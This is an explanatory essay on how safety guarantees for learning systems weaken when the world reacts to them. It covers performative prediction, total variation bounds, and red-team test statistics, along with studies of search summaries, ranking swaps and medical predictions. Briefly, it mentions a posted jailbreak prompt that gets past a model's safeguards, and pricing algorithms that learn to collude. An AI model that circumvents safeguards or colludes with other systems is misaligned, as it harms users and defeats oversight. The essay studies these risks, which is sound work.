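# Safe learning when the world reacts to the AI system

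## What is safe learning, and what changes when the world reacts?

Safe learning is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that improve from data or experience while keeping the harm they cause within a limit. Engineers want it for robots, vehicles, medical software and content filters. They usually establish safety by trying the system on cases where they already know the right answer, counting the failures, and putting the system into use if the count is low enough. The test cases nearly always come from before the system was in use. Once it is in use, the people it affects may change what they do in response, and the test results then describe conditions that no longer hold. Fisheries managers face a similar problem, because they estimate fish stocks from data that their own decisions help to produce.

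### A filter with a 5% limit

A messaging service might use a filter to stop scams and threats. The filter is a learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. It scores each message by how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which here is "block above the threshold". Its distribution is the pattern of messages that reach the filter, including how often each kind occurs. For example, there might be many ordinary greetings and smaller numbers of fake parcel notices and threats.

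The service now announces that the filter will let through no more than 5% of harmful messages. This is a safety guarantee, a statement that the rate or probability of a defined harm stays below a set limit, given stated assumptions. The 5% is a share of harmful messages, not of all messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing leaves an inbox 99.9% clean, even though it misses every harmful message.

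Where could the 5% come from? One standard recipe is conformal risk control, which *CARE* (2026), a paper on catching errors in AI-written medical summaries, sets out formally. Applied to the filter, it goes like this. The service collects *n* harmful messages that played no part in training and counts how many the filter misses at each possible threshold. It then picks the most lenient threshold at which

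(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 999 test messages, the filter may miss at most 49. The extra 1 on top counts the next harmful message as a miss in advance. By the theorem, the chance of missing that next message is then at most 5%, averaged over which test messages the service happened to collect. The theorem requires exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the thousand messages are equally likely, so nothing about the messages reveals which one is new. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the same method to a higher-stakes problem, screening synthetic DNA orders for hazardous sequences, and limits the expected share of hazards missed.

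### Safety while learning and safety after learning

The filter discussed so far is a finished product, but many systems learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and adjusts its policy. Some of the actions it tries will be bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing again and again. Such training is unsafe even if the finished robot is perfectly safe.

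Safety after learning requires only that the finished system stay within its limit, while safety during learning requires that no trial along the way do unacceptable harm. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls these "safe deployment" and "safe exploration". The second is stricter because every intermediate policy has to satisfy the safety constraint, not just the last (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A method that only has to end up safe can explore freely and learn efficiently, with penalties to steer it towards safe behaviour. A method that has to be safe throughout explores less, and it needs either a lot of prior knowledge about its surroundings or a safe initial policy that it can widen step by step as evidence comes in. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow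 a learner to perform poorly for a while but require it to stay safe the whole time.

The messaging service faces the same choice. To find out whether a new kind of message is harmful, it could deliver a few and wait for complaints, but each harmful one would expose a user to a scam. The 5% guarantee applies to the finished filter and does not cover these messages. Blocking every doubtful message would avoid the harm, but the service would not learn which ones were harmful.

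### The assumption beneath both demands

Both kinds of safety usually rest on the assumption that future cases will resemble the test cases. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes the statistician David Hand, who thought this assumption was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

How much hangs on it? *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the assumption from the mathematics. The researchers first split real data at random into a half for setting the threshold and a half for testing, so that the two halves matched by construction. Rules with a certified error limit broke that limit in 0–2% of the splits. A naive rule with no such certificate broke it in 20–68% of splits on one kind of data and 34–52% on another. Then the researchers built artificial data in which the test cases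 came from different groups than the cases behind the threshold. The design allowed a certified rule to break its limit in 10% of runs. For one such rule, the 95% confidence interval for the actual failure rate ran from 19% to 37%. The formulas were the same as before and the arithmetic was still right. Only the match between past and future had gone. (The researchers chose the size of the shift themselves, so these figures show that a certificate can fail this way, and not how badly a given real one will.)

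The DNA filter has the same weakness. If the calibration data leave out a whole biological family of hazards, exchangeability fails for that family. This is a problem because unfamiliar hazards are exactly what we want the filter to catch.

Guarantees of safety during learning depend on their own version of the assumption. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm stays within its safety budget in every episode of learning. The proof requires a backup policy that is already safe. It also requires surroundings that follow a fixed rule, which the learner doesn't know at first but which stays the same in every episode. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm in a laboratory, but a much stronger one for a system that operates among people.

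### Outside change and reaction

An environment is non-stationary if its distribution or rules of change alter over time, whatever the reason, but the reason matters a good deal for safety. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) illustrates the two main reasons with a hospital. As the population around the hospital ages, the mix of patients changes. This is outside change, because it would have happened with or without any software. The hospital then installs a model that decides how urgently each patient needs care, and patients begin to arrive in a different pattern because of it. This second change is a reaction, because deploying the system caused it.

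Researchers call shifts that happen regardless of the model exogenous, and shifts the model causes endogenous or performative. Real shifts are usually a mix of the two, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data at any moment as a weighted mixture of a response to the deployed model and drift that is independent of it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) observes that machine learning algorithms are commonly designed as if they had no influence on the world, even in content recommendation, where the choice of what to show can change users' tastes or drive users away.

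Outside change can be severe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists pandemics and financial crises as examples, and no one's test data contained those in advance. But outside change happens whether or not the hospital buys the model, so the hospital can observe it. Old admission records contain the ageing trend, and a test on last year's patients gives some idea of how well the model handles it. Patients cannot respond to a model that does not exist yet, so no data set from before its launch, however large, contains their response. Data from an earlier model do not fill the gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that the data one deployed model produces do not, in general, reveal how any other model would perform once deployed.

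A simulation can help, but it includes only the responses its designers thought of. A pilot can also help, but it is already a small deployment, and people may respond differently to one hospital's experiment than to a national system.

A safety measure can also cause the world to react. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies a controller that steers a machine among other moving agents. The designers record how the other agents move around the machine, calculate the margin needed to keep it safe with the desired probability, and install that margin. The machine is now more cautious, so the other agents move differently around it, and the recordings used to calculate the margin are out of date.

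Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, go further and argue that the problem grows as a system succeeds, because the harder it exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour and the sooner the pattern disappears. Their position paper relies on examples and a formal sketch and does not measure the effect. They also allow that for weak systems the reaction may be small enough for performance to stay within bounds. Whether a guarantee holds therefore depends partly on the size of the reaction.

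### The forms that reaction takes

The most familiar form is people adapting to gain an advantage, which researchers call strategic classification. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates their symptoms because they know that "high-risk" patients get extra care after leaving hospital. This changes the model's input but not the patient's illness.

Scammers do this to filters, and an example with invented numbers shows how it affects the guarantee. Suppose that 1,000 harmful messages arrive each day, 950 crude and 50 cunning, and that the filter catches all the crude ones and none of the cunning ones. It misses exactly 5%. If the senders of 100 crude messages learn the cunning wording, 150 messages get through, or 15%. If the senders of 600 crude messages give up instead, the same 50 cunning messages get through, but out of 400, which is 12.5%. The filter has then exceeded its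 limit even though no more harmful messages get through than before. A guarantee about a rate can therefore fail either because more harmful messages get through or because fewer easily caught ones are sent, and the service can't tell which from the rate alone.

People also follow or defy predictions without trying to game them. In one example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks on it. In another, a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, and drivers fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published prediction can still come true under some conditions. If the outcome varies continuously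 with the published prediction, and both lie between 0 and 1, then at least one prediction will come true after it is published. This is because, on a graph of outcome against prediction, a continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

A prediction that comes true can still be harmful. In one of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the model scores well. In another, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the staff arrange extra follow-up, and the patient stays at home. This model looks wrong because its prediction helped keep the patient out of hospital. Anyone who judges safety by accuracy would prefer the first model.

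Other automated systems also adjust. Trivedi and colleagues point to pricing algorithms that learn while competing with one another and end up setting prices above the competitive level, without communicating explicitly or being designed to collude. Testing one such algorithm against rivals with fixed prices would not have revealed this.

Institutions change their rules, usually more slowly. Financial regulators have repeatedly changed theirs in response to algorithmic trading, and when software starts to screen job applicants, recruiters may adjust their criteria and personnel departments may revise their procedures. Trivedi and colleagues stress that developers can update a model in days, while new laws, skills and habits take weeks, months or years. A first month without visible reactions is therefore some evidence about how scammers will respond, but hardly any about how legislators will.

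Finally, a system's outputs affect its later training data. A bank that lends on a model's advice learns only whether approved applicants repay, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. The message filter has the same problem, because recipients don't complain about messages they never received. In this case the data can be skewed even if nobody changes their behaviour, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The forms can also combine. When a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause a default. The default then enters the next training set as apparent confirmation of the rating.

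### Adaptive management

Ecologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, warned that a manager who follows the policy that looks best may bring a fishery to a steady state that is not the best one and does not produce the data needed to find the best one. The ecologist C. S. Holling led the wider effort, and Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978), including Walters and Hilborn, set out the approach in the book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. In its developed form, adaptive management means managing a natural resource so that each policy also tests competing hypotheses about how the resource responds. It matters here because the manager's own harvest changes the stock that the manager is trying to estimate. As Walters and Holling (1990) put it in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*,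 "the act of management changes the system being managed". A manager who always fishes the stock down to the same level never learns how many young fish a large spawning stock would produce. The parallel with AI is not exact, since fish do not study a quota and plan around it as scammers study a filter. Fishing fleets are a closer parallel, because fishers invest in boats and search for fish in ways that managers neither fully monitor nor fully control, as described in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), an overview of a book by Walters from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA).

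## How much of a safety guarantee survives the system's own effect on its data?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models mathematically how a learning system affects its own data. With that model and a standard fact about probabilities, we can work out how much of a guarantee remains after the world reacts. Roughly, a guaranteed harm rate can rise by as much as the share of cases that the reaction changes. A limit on a common harm often remains useful after such a rise, but a limit on a rare harm usually doesn't.

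### The distribution map

Researchers write the full list of a learning system's parameters, its adjustable numbers, as θ (theta). In a message filter, θ might include a weight for each word and the threshold for blocking. In the textbook account, cases come from one fixed distribution D, and the developer looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on D. The loss is a number that measures how bad the output was in one case.

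Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ). For each possible model, the map gives the distribution of cases that appears once that model is in use. The loss that counts is then

PR(θ) = the average loss of θ on cases from D(θ),

which they call the performative risk. The symbol θ appears twice on the right because a change to the filter alters both which messages it blocks and which messages arrive. A test before launch covers only the first effect.

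The paper illustrates this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender with two equally large groups of borrowers, where 70% of one group and 30% of the other default. A model trained on these records predicts 70% and 30%. The lender then charges the first group more and the second group less, and the default rates move to 72% and 28%. The model is now slightly wrong about both groups, yet its average squared error falls from 0.210 to 0.202 because the outcomes have become easier to predict. If the rates had moved to 68% and 32% instead, the error would have risen to 0.218, even though the test results before launch would have been identical.

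Because D(θ) depends only on θ, the model leaves out outside change and memory, both of which matter in practice. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment always reacts to a deployed model as if it were the first one. A service that withdrew a bad filter would then get its old mix of messages back, but real scammers who have learned a better wording will probably keep using it. Later versions of the theory therefore let the next data distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model.

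### Measuring the reaction

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by its sensitivity, ε (epsilon). A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The left side is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. The right side is ε times the distance between the two lists of parameters. So ε is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the model, and if ε is zero, nobody reacts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) still uses this definition.

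*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives a simple case in which ε is proportional to the strength of a prediction's effect and to the share of people a one-unit change in the model affects.

Sensitivity in this form works well for losses that change gradually with the data, but badly for harms that either happen or don't. Suppose a filter blocks every message with a harm score above 0.50, and a tenth of all harmful messages score exactly 0.51. Their senders make a trivial edit that lowers the score to 0.49. The filter now misses all of these messages, even though the earth mover's distance between the old and new score distributions of harmful messages is only a tenth of 0.02, or 0.002.

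For yes-or-no harms, the useful measure is the total variation distance. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, gives the standard definition:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Here P and Q are two distributions, and an event A is any yes-or-no property of a case, such as "contains a link" or "the filter misses it". P(A) is the share of cases under P that have the property. The total variation distance is the largest difference between P and Q in the share of cases with any one property. It is also the smallest share of cases that must be replaced to turn P into Q. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they share no cases. In the trivial edit example, it is 0.10.

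### From the tested rate to the rate after deployment

The basic bound now takes one line. Let P be the distribution in the test, let Q be the distribution after deployment, and let A be the event "the system causes the harm in this case". The tested harm rate is P(A) and the rate after deployment is Q(A). The total variation distance is the largest gap over all events, so it is at least as large as the gap for this one. Therefore

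Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

The harm rate after deployment is at most the tested rate plus the total variation distance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper about people who adapt to classifiers, uses the same step for any loss between 0 and 1. Baranovski notes that for a loss between 0 and a maximum M, the distance is multiplied by M. If a single error can cost a hospital up to €100,000, a distance of 1% can add up to €1,000 to the average cost per case.

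If the reaction shifts 10% of the harmful messages, the message filter with the 5% limit may miss up to 15% of them. The earlier example of scammers who learn the cunning wording reaches this bound exactly, because their messages change from a kind the filter always catches to a kind it always misses. The example in which 600 crude messages disappear also reaches its bound. The cunning share of the mix rises from 5% to 12.5%, a total variation distance of 7.5%, and the miss rate rises by the same amount. The distance is this small even though more than half of the harmful messages disappeared, because it depends on the change in the mix and not on how many people changed their behaviour.

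The bound is a worst case, reached only if every new case is a harmful failure and every case it replaces was handled safely. People trying to beat the system can come close to that, since they move to wherever the system fails. Other reactions don't specifically follow the system's failures. Suppose a new fashion in wording replaces a random tenth of the harmful messages, and the filter misses 20% of the new kind. The overall miss rate then rises from 5% to 6.5%, well short of 15%. A different shift could even lower the rate, because the inequality holds in both directions. To promise a rate below 15%, however, a developer would need to know where the cases moved as well as the size of the shift.

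The size of the system's effect on its data is hard to measure. Almost every message is unique, so two batches of text compared directly would look completely different even if nothing had changed. Analysts have to sort the messages into categories first, and they then miss any shift within a category. Some calibration methods, such as the one in *Performative Risk Control* (2025), assume an upper limit on the effect and build in a margin for it.

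### Rare harms

Many AI safety tests look for failures that should almost never happen. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at *p* = 0.1% and smaller at higher rates. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Statisticians shorten this calculation to the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

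*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to published sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or one in 701, on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times would get a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

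These guarantees assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the release shifts 1% of the prompts, the bound after 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times as much. The same shift would raise the filter's limit only from 5% to 6%.

| Upper bound from the test | Shift | Upper bound after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 3 times |
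| 5% | 1% | 6% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 0.001% | 1% | 1.001% | about 1,000 times |

The last row would take 300,000 clean trials, a hundred times as many as the row above, and would lower the final figure only from 1.1% to 1.001%. Past a certain point, further testing on old cases is almost useless, and the developer would do better to find out how users will react.

A 1% shift adds one percentage point to every limit, whether the harm is rare or common. That increase matters a great deal when the limit is very low, because developers set very low limits where each failure is very serious. If a model holds a million conversations a day, raising the rate of harmful ones from 0.1% to 1.1% could raise their number from 1,000 to 11,000 a day.

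The worst case could happen in practice. If someone posts a prompt online that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and one conversation in a hundred then uses it, nearly all the new cases will be failures. If the prompt works only a tenth of the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.2%, which is far below 1.1% but still twice the original bound.

For open-ended chatbots, a more basic difficulty is that nobody may know what P is. What a user types next depends partly on what the model has just answered. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that writing down a distribution over conversations does not show that future conversations will follow it. They argue that benchmark averages cannot serve as guarantees unless developers can justify the link between the test and later use. They think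 such a justification may be possible for a narrow, well-defined workflow.

### One certificate, many updates

Developers usually update a model after deploying it. Suppose a service updates its filter every month and tests each version on the same original set of messages. Every version misses 5% of them and passes the test, but each update causes a further 1% of the harmful messages to change.

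Total variation distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first distribution to the last is at most the sum of the steps between them. After ten updates of 1% each, the distance from the original messages can therefore be as much as 10%. The filter's limit rises from 5% to 15%, and a 0.1% limit would rise to 10.1%, about a hundred times its starting value. An analyst who compared each month only with the month before would see ten changes of 1% and might not worry about any of them.

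Baranovski uses a formula of this kind for drift over time, in which the data can change between two dates by at most a constant times a power of the time between them. In the simplest case, the bound grows in proportion to time. With a drift of up to 1% a month, it reaches 100% after 100 months, and the original test then no longer limits the harm rate.

But shifts can also cancel out. In sixteen years of US flight delays, Baranovski found that the best predictor changed with the seasons and then changed back, so old data remained useful. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and the old data became misleading. Reactions to a filter could follow either pattern. Senders may return to an old wording when a filter no longer blocks it, while a new trick that works is likely to stay in use. Retraining can converge if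 the data's sensitivity to the filter is low enough, but the messages at that point may be very different from those in the original test.

A series of updates can also make a system worse when the world around it does not change. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to let makers of medical software update approved products without a new review each time, if they followed an agreed procedure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such procedures. One accepts an update that beats the current version on at least one measure and is no more than a small margin worse on any other. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates in a row could each lose a point on the same measure and still pass. Chance errors in the tests also let some bad updates through.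 Feng, Emerson and Simon call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last.

In the simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple rules that did not control errors over the whole series of approvals. Two policies that did control these errors limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations held the patient population constant. If patients and doctors also react, the maker has to account for the shift in the population in addition to any decline in the software's performance.

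### Do stronger policies cause larger shifts?

The distribution map describes one prediction and one response. Many AI systems take a long series of actions among people and other programs, each with aims of their own. In June 2026 Trivedi and colleagues gave a definition for that setting. A system in state *s* takes action *a*, moves to a new state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and receives a reward R(*s*, *a*). Training normally treats P and R as fixed. They speak of endogenous non-stationarity when deploying a policy π changes either of them through the responses of others:

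P_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ≠ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)  or  R_π(*s*, *a*) ≠ R(*s*, *a*).

They measure the cost by a gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. J_train is this total in the world of the historical data, and J_deploy is the total in the world that includes the reactions. If the reward is minus one for every harm and zero otherwise, the gap between the two is the expected number of extra harms, with later ones counting for less.

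Here they restate their argument that success makes the problem worse, claiming that "stronger policies may induce larger shifts". If this is right, guarantees will get weaker as AI improves. The support for this claim comes mainly from a proposition that splits the effect of an improvement in two. The improvement raises the deployed system's reward if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed, but it also makes others adapt, which lowers the reward. If the improvement raises the reward by 3 units and the adaptation lowers it by 5, the system ends up 2 units worse off.

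That calculation is correct, but the proposition simply assumes that adaptation hurts the system enough to outweigh the direct gain. It also uses the size of the response to measure how aggressively a policy exploits old patterns. It therefore explains how a better policy could do worse after deployment, but gives no reason to expect more capable policies to provoke bigger reactions.

Work on sensitivity suggests that a model's effect on its data depends more directly on how many people use it than on how accurate it is. For a traffic app, *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) treats the sensitivity ε as proportional to the number of users. A mediocre forecast on every phone in a city can therefore change traffic more than an excellent forecast with fifty users. The same paper notes that ε also grows when people can more easily manipulate the features a model relies on.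 A stronger model might rely on features that are harder to fake, and so cause a smaller shift.

A firm's market position also affects how much it can steer its users. In the model in *Performative Power* (2022), a monopoly can have considerable power to do this, but as few as two firms can end up with none if they compete with perfectly interchangeable services. These results are theoretical, like the proposition they qualify, but they make it hard to defend a simple link between a system's capability and how strongly people react to it.

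Greater capability can still increase the reaction indirectly, through the number of people affected and what they stand to gain. Better systems tend to attract more users, and a filter that stops 99% of scams gives scammers more reason to look for a gap than one that stops 10%. A safety guarantee from a launch with a thousand users may therefore fail at ten million, even if the model hasn't changed.

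### Learning from data that the model has changed

When a safety guarantee becomes outdated, an obvious response is to collect new data after launch. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how much can be learned from such data. One of their examples is a job centre that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. Some find work as a result, which changes their records, and the centre then retrains its model on the changed records. The question is whether the new model will work for job seekers elsewhere, who have not been through this process.

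In their basic theorem, a developer starts with a random sample of *n* people and trains a model T times. Between rounds, up to *m* people in the sample change because of the predictions. The theorem compares the final model's error on the original population with the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve there. With high probability, and in simplified form,

excess error ≤ S(*n*) + K · g(T) · (*m*/*n*)^(1/*p*).

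The first term, S(*n*), shrinks as the sample grows, as in ordinary statistics. In the second term, K is a constant, *p* is at least 1 and depends on the version of the earth mover's distance used, and *m*/*n* is the share of the sample that changed. If that share stays the same as the sample grows, the second term does not shrink, so no amount of data brings the bound down to zero.

The factor g(T) depends on how strongly people react to the model and how much their reactions change the model when it is retrained. Rodemann and colleagues combine the two into one number, *k*. After six rounds of training, g(T) is 31 if *k* is 2, and 5 if *k* is 1. If *k* is one half, g(T) never exceeds 2, however many rounds there are. With a single round there is no retraining, and g(T) is zero.

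They prove that the upper bound on the error grows with *m*, so the guarantee weakens as a model affects its data more. They conclude that the model can also learn less from that data, which goes further than the theorem. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, and some changes to the data may do no harm. The proof also requires a loss function with a single well-defined minimum (a "strongly convex" loss). Simple models such as logistic regression can meet that condition, but deep neural networks generally do not.

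Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency, a 2% sample of the labour market from 1975 to 2017 with more than 60 million rows. Of the 60,147 people in their study who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one changed entry in their records fourteen days later. For a logistic regression retrained on the changed records, the gap between its error in the wider population and its error on those records was at most about 0.3, with 95% confidence. Of that bound, 0.29 came from the 3% whose records changed and only 0.01 from the limited sample size. A gap of 0.3 would be large, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an average error of about 0.69 on the same scale.

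The researchers call this a "mere illustration". They had no record of historical predictions, so they could not check whether a prediction had caused any of the 1,816 changes. The second part of the study, which was partly a simulation, assigned between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers to training according to their predicted risk, and assumed that the training worked for everyone. The bound rose as more people received training. This confirms how the formula behaves with realistic data, but it doesn't measure how much worse a real job centre's predictions become.

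The German figures can also go into the simpler bound for harm rates, because Rodemann and colleagues define *m*/*n* as the total variation distance between the sample before and after a round. By their formula, if 3% of this sample changed and the sample is representative, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3.1% of the population would change. After two weeks, a 5% limit on some harm in this population would therefore rise to 8.1%, and a 0.1% limit would rise to 3.2%, which is 32 times as high.

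A representative share does not guarantee that people outside the sample react in the same direction. In the paper's worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the wider population defies them. For example, a navigation company might test a new model in San Francisco, where drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, and then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The trial would make the model look better than it is, and retraining on the trial data would make matters worse.

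The paper recommends keeping the first model, trained before anyone had reacted, and using the later data to estimate how many people react. If the reaction is similar each time, the margin of error in that estimate halves after four rounds. But each round also exposes people to a model whose effects are still uncertain.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) gives a more hopeful result. A problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if enough examples will, with high probability, produce a classifier close to the best one available. The paper proves that, for the kinds of reaction it studies, every problem that is PAC learnable in a world that doesn't react stays PAC learnable in one that does. The method uses only data from before deployment and corrects the loss for the expected reaction.

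The two results are compatible because they assume different things. Rodemann and colleagues assume only that small changes in the model or the data cause limited changes in what follows, while Kirev and colleagues assume that the developer knows what type of reaction to expect. A developer who knows this can correct for the reaction in advance, but assuming the wrong type leaves an error that more data of the old kind will not remove. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give the example of a model in which people change only the features that a classifier uses, when in fact their efforts also change the outcome being predicted.

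## How strongly do people and institutions react to deployed AI?

Measured reactions range from very strong to almost none. In two randomised experiments on web search, a change at the top of the results page altered what users did in nearly one search in five. In a recent hospital trial, most doctors largely ignored a very accurate risk score. Good measurements are still rare, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the reaction from everything else that changed. The clearest results come from studies that randomly chose who would get a system.

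### AI summaries and visits to websites

Google answers many searches with an AI Overview, an AI-written summary of other people's web pages that usually appears above the links to them. Publishers fear that people who read the summary will not visit the pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* with 1,065 people in the United States, who let a browser extension record their Google searches for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every summary and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. A control group saw the normal Google page. More than 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

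When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who could not. The summaries cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without one from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically when Google produced no summary, so the summaries probably caused the difference. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was roughly 15% of clicks.

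Nearly all the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Summaries further down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position, and it may put summaries lower for searches where people want to visit a site anyway.

This reaction can make the summaries look better than they are. If a company counts a search that ends without a click as a question answered, the summaries appear to have answered many more questions. But in a survey at the end of the trial, people without summaries said they found information just as easily as people with them and rated the results just as highly. Checking the summaries for accuracy would not reveal the effect, because a correct summary can still reduce visits to a website.

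The study is a preliminary draft, and its participants were paid volunteers using one browser on desktop computers. A more basic limit is that the researchers assigned each user separately, so publishers faced the same market whichever group a user was in. The trial therefore measures how users react, but not how publishers do. The summaries depend on publishers' material, and Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers who lose traffic may produce less or worse material. The trial lasted two weeks, which is far too short to observe this.

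People's reactions to an AI system can spoil an experiment. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, every time they searched. Many uninstalled the extension, and many others installed rival extensions to get around it. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer websites than the control group, but they were probably the people who liked AI Mode best, so Agarwal and Sen treat that result as exploratory.

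### Rankings that confirm themselves

A search engine's ranking predicts which result the user wants, but it also influences which one the user picks. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this influence with a browser extension that sometimes swapped two results before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly all on Google.

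Google's first result had a click rate of 43% in its usual place and 24% when it was swapped with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. On Bing, swapping the first two results lowered the top one's click rate by 26 points, although that figure is based on only about 500 clicks. Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier observational study of search advertising (2015), which *Performative Power* reanalyses, similarly found that an advert in the first slot drew about 21% more clicks than one in the second.

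A drop of 19 points in one result's click rate means the total variation distance between the two patterns of clicks is at least 19%. If a harm limited to 5% depended on where people click, a shift of that size could raise its rate to 24% in the worst case. By comparison, the shift in the German employment records, whatever its cause, was 3%.

Under every arrangement in the experiment, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. If clicks were used to judge the ranking, almost any result placed first would therefore seem to belong there. Users' reaction makes the ranking look better than it is, and monitoring clicks would not reveal this. The rankings are close to a stable point, which is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it induces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, since the data contain no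 evidence against the model even if a better one exists.

When the researchers deliberately swapped results, Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there. This suggests that Google's order reflects relevance to some extent, which ordinary clicks could not have revealed. The swaps involved only the top three results, all of which were probably reasonable answers, so the experiment does not show that people would click on rubbish if it came first. The researchers also recruited the 85 participants from their own acquaintances and contacts, who are not a cross-section of the public.

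### Medical predictions that change the treatment

The earlier hospital forecasts of death and readmission were examples of self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions, whose measured accuracy can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens.

Medical researchers often grade a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that it gave better odds of survival to a random patient who survived than to a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

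In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

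Suppose that, when everyone is treated, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survive for six months. The AUC for predicting survival from growth rate is then 0.60. If the patients with fast tumours are no longer treated, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because growth rate now separates the survivors from the dead more sharply.

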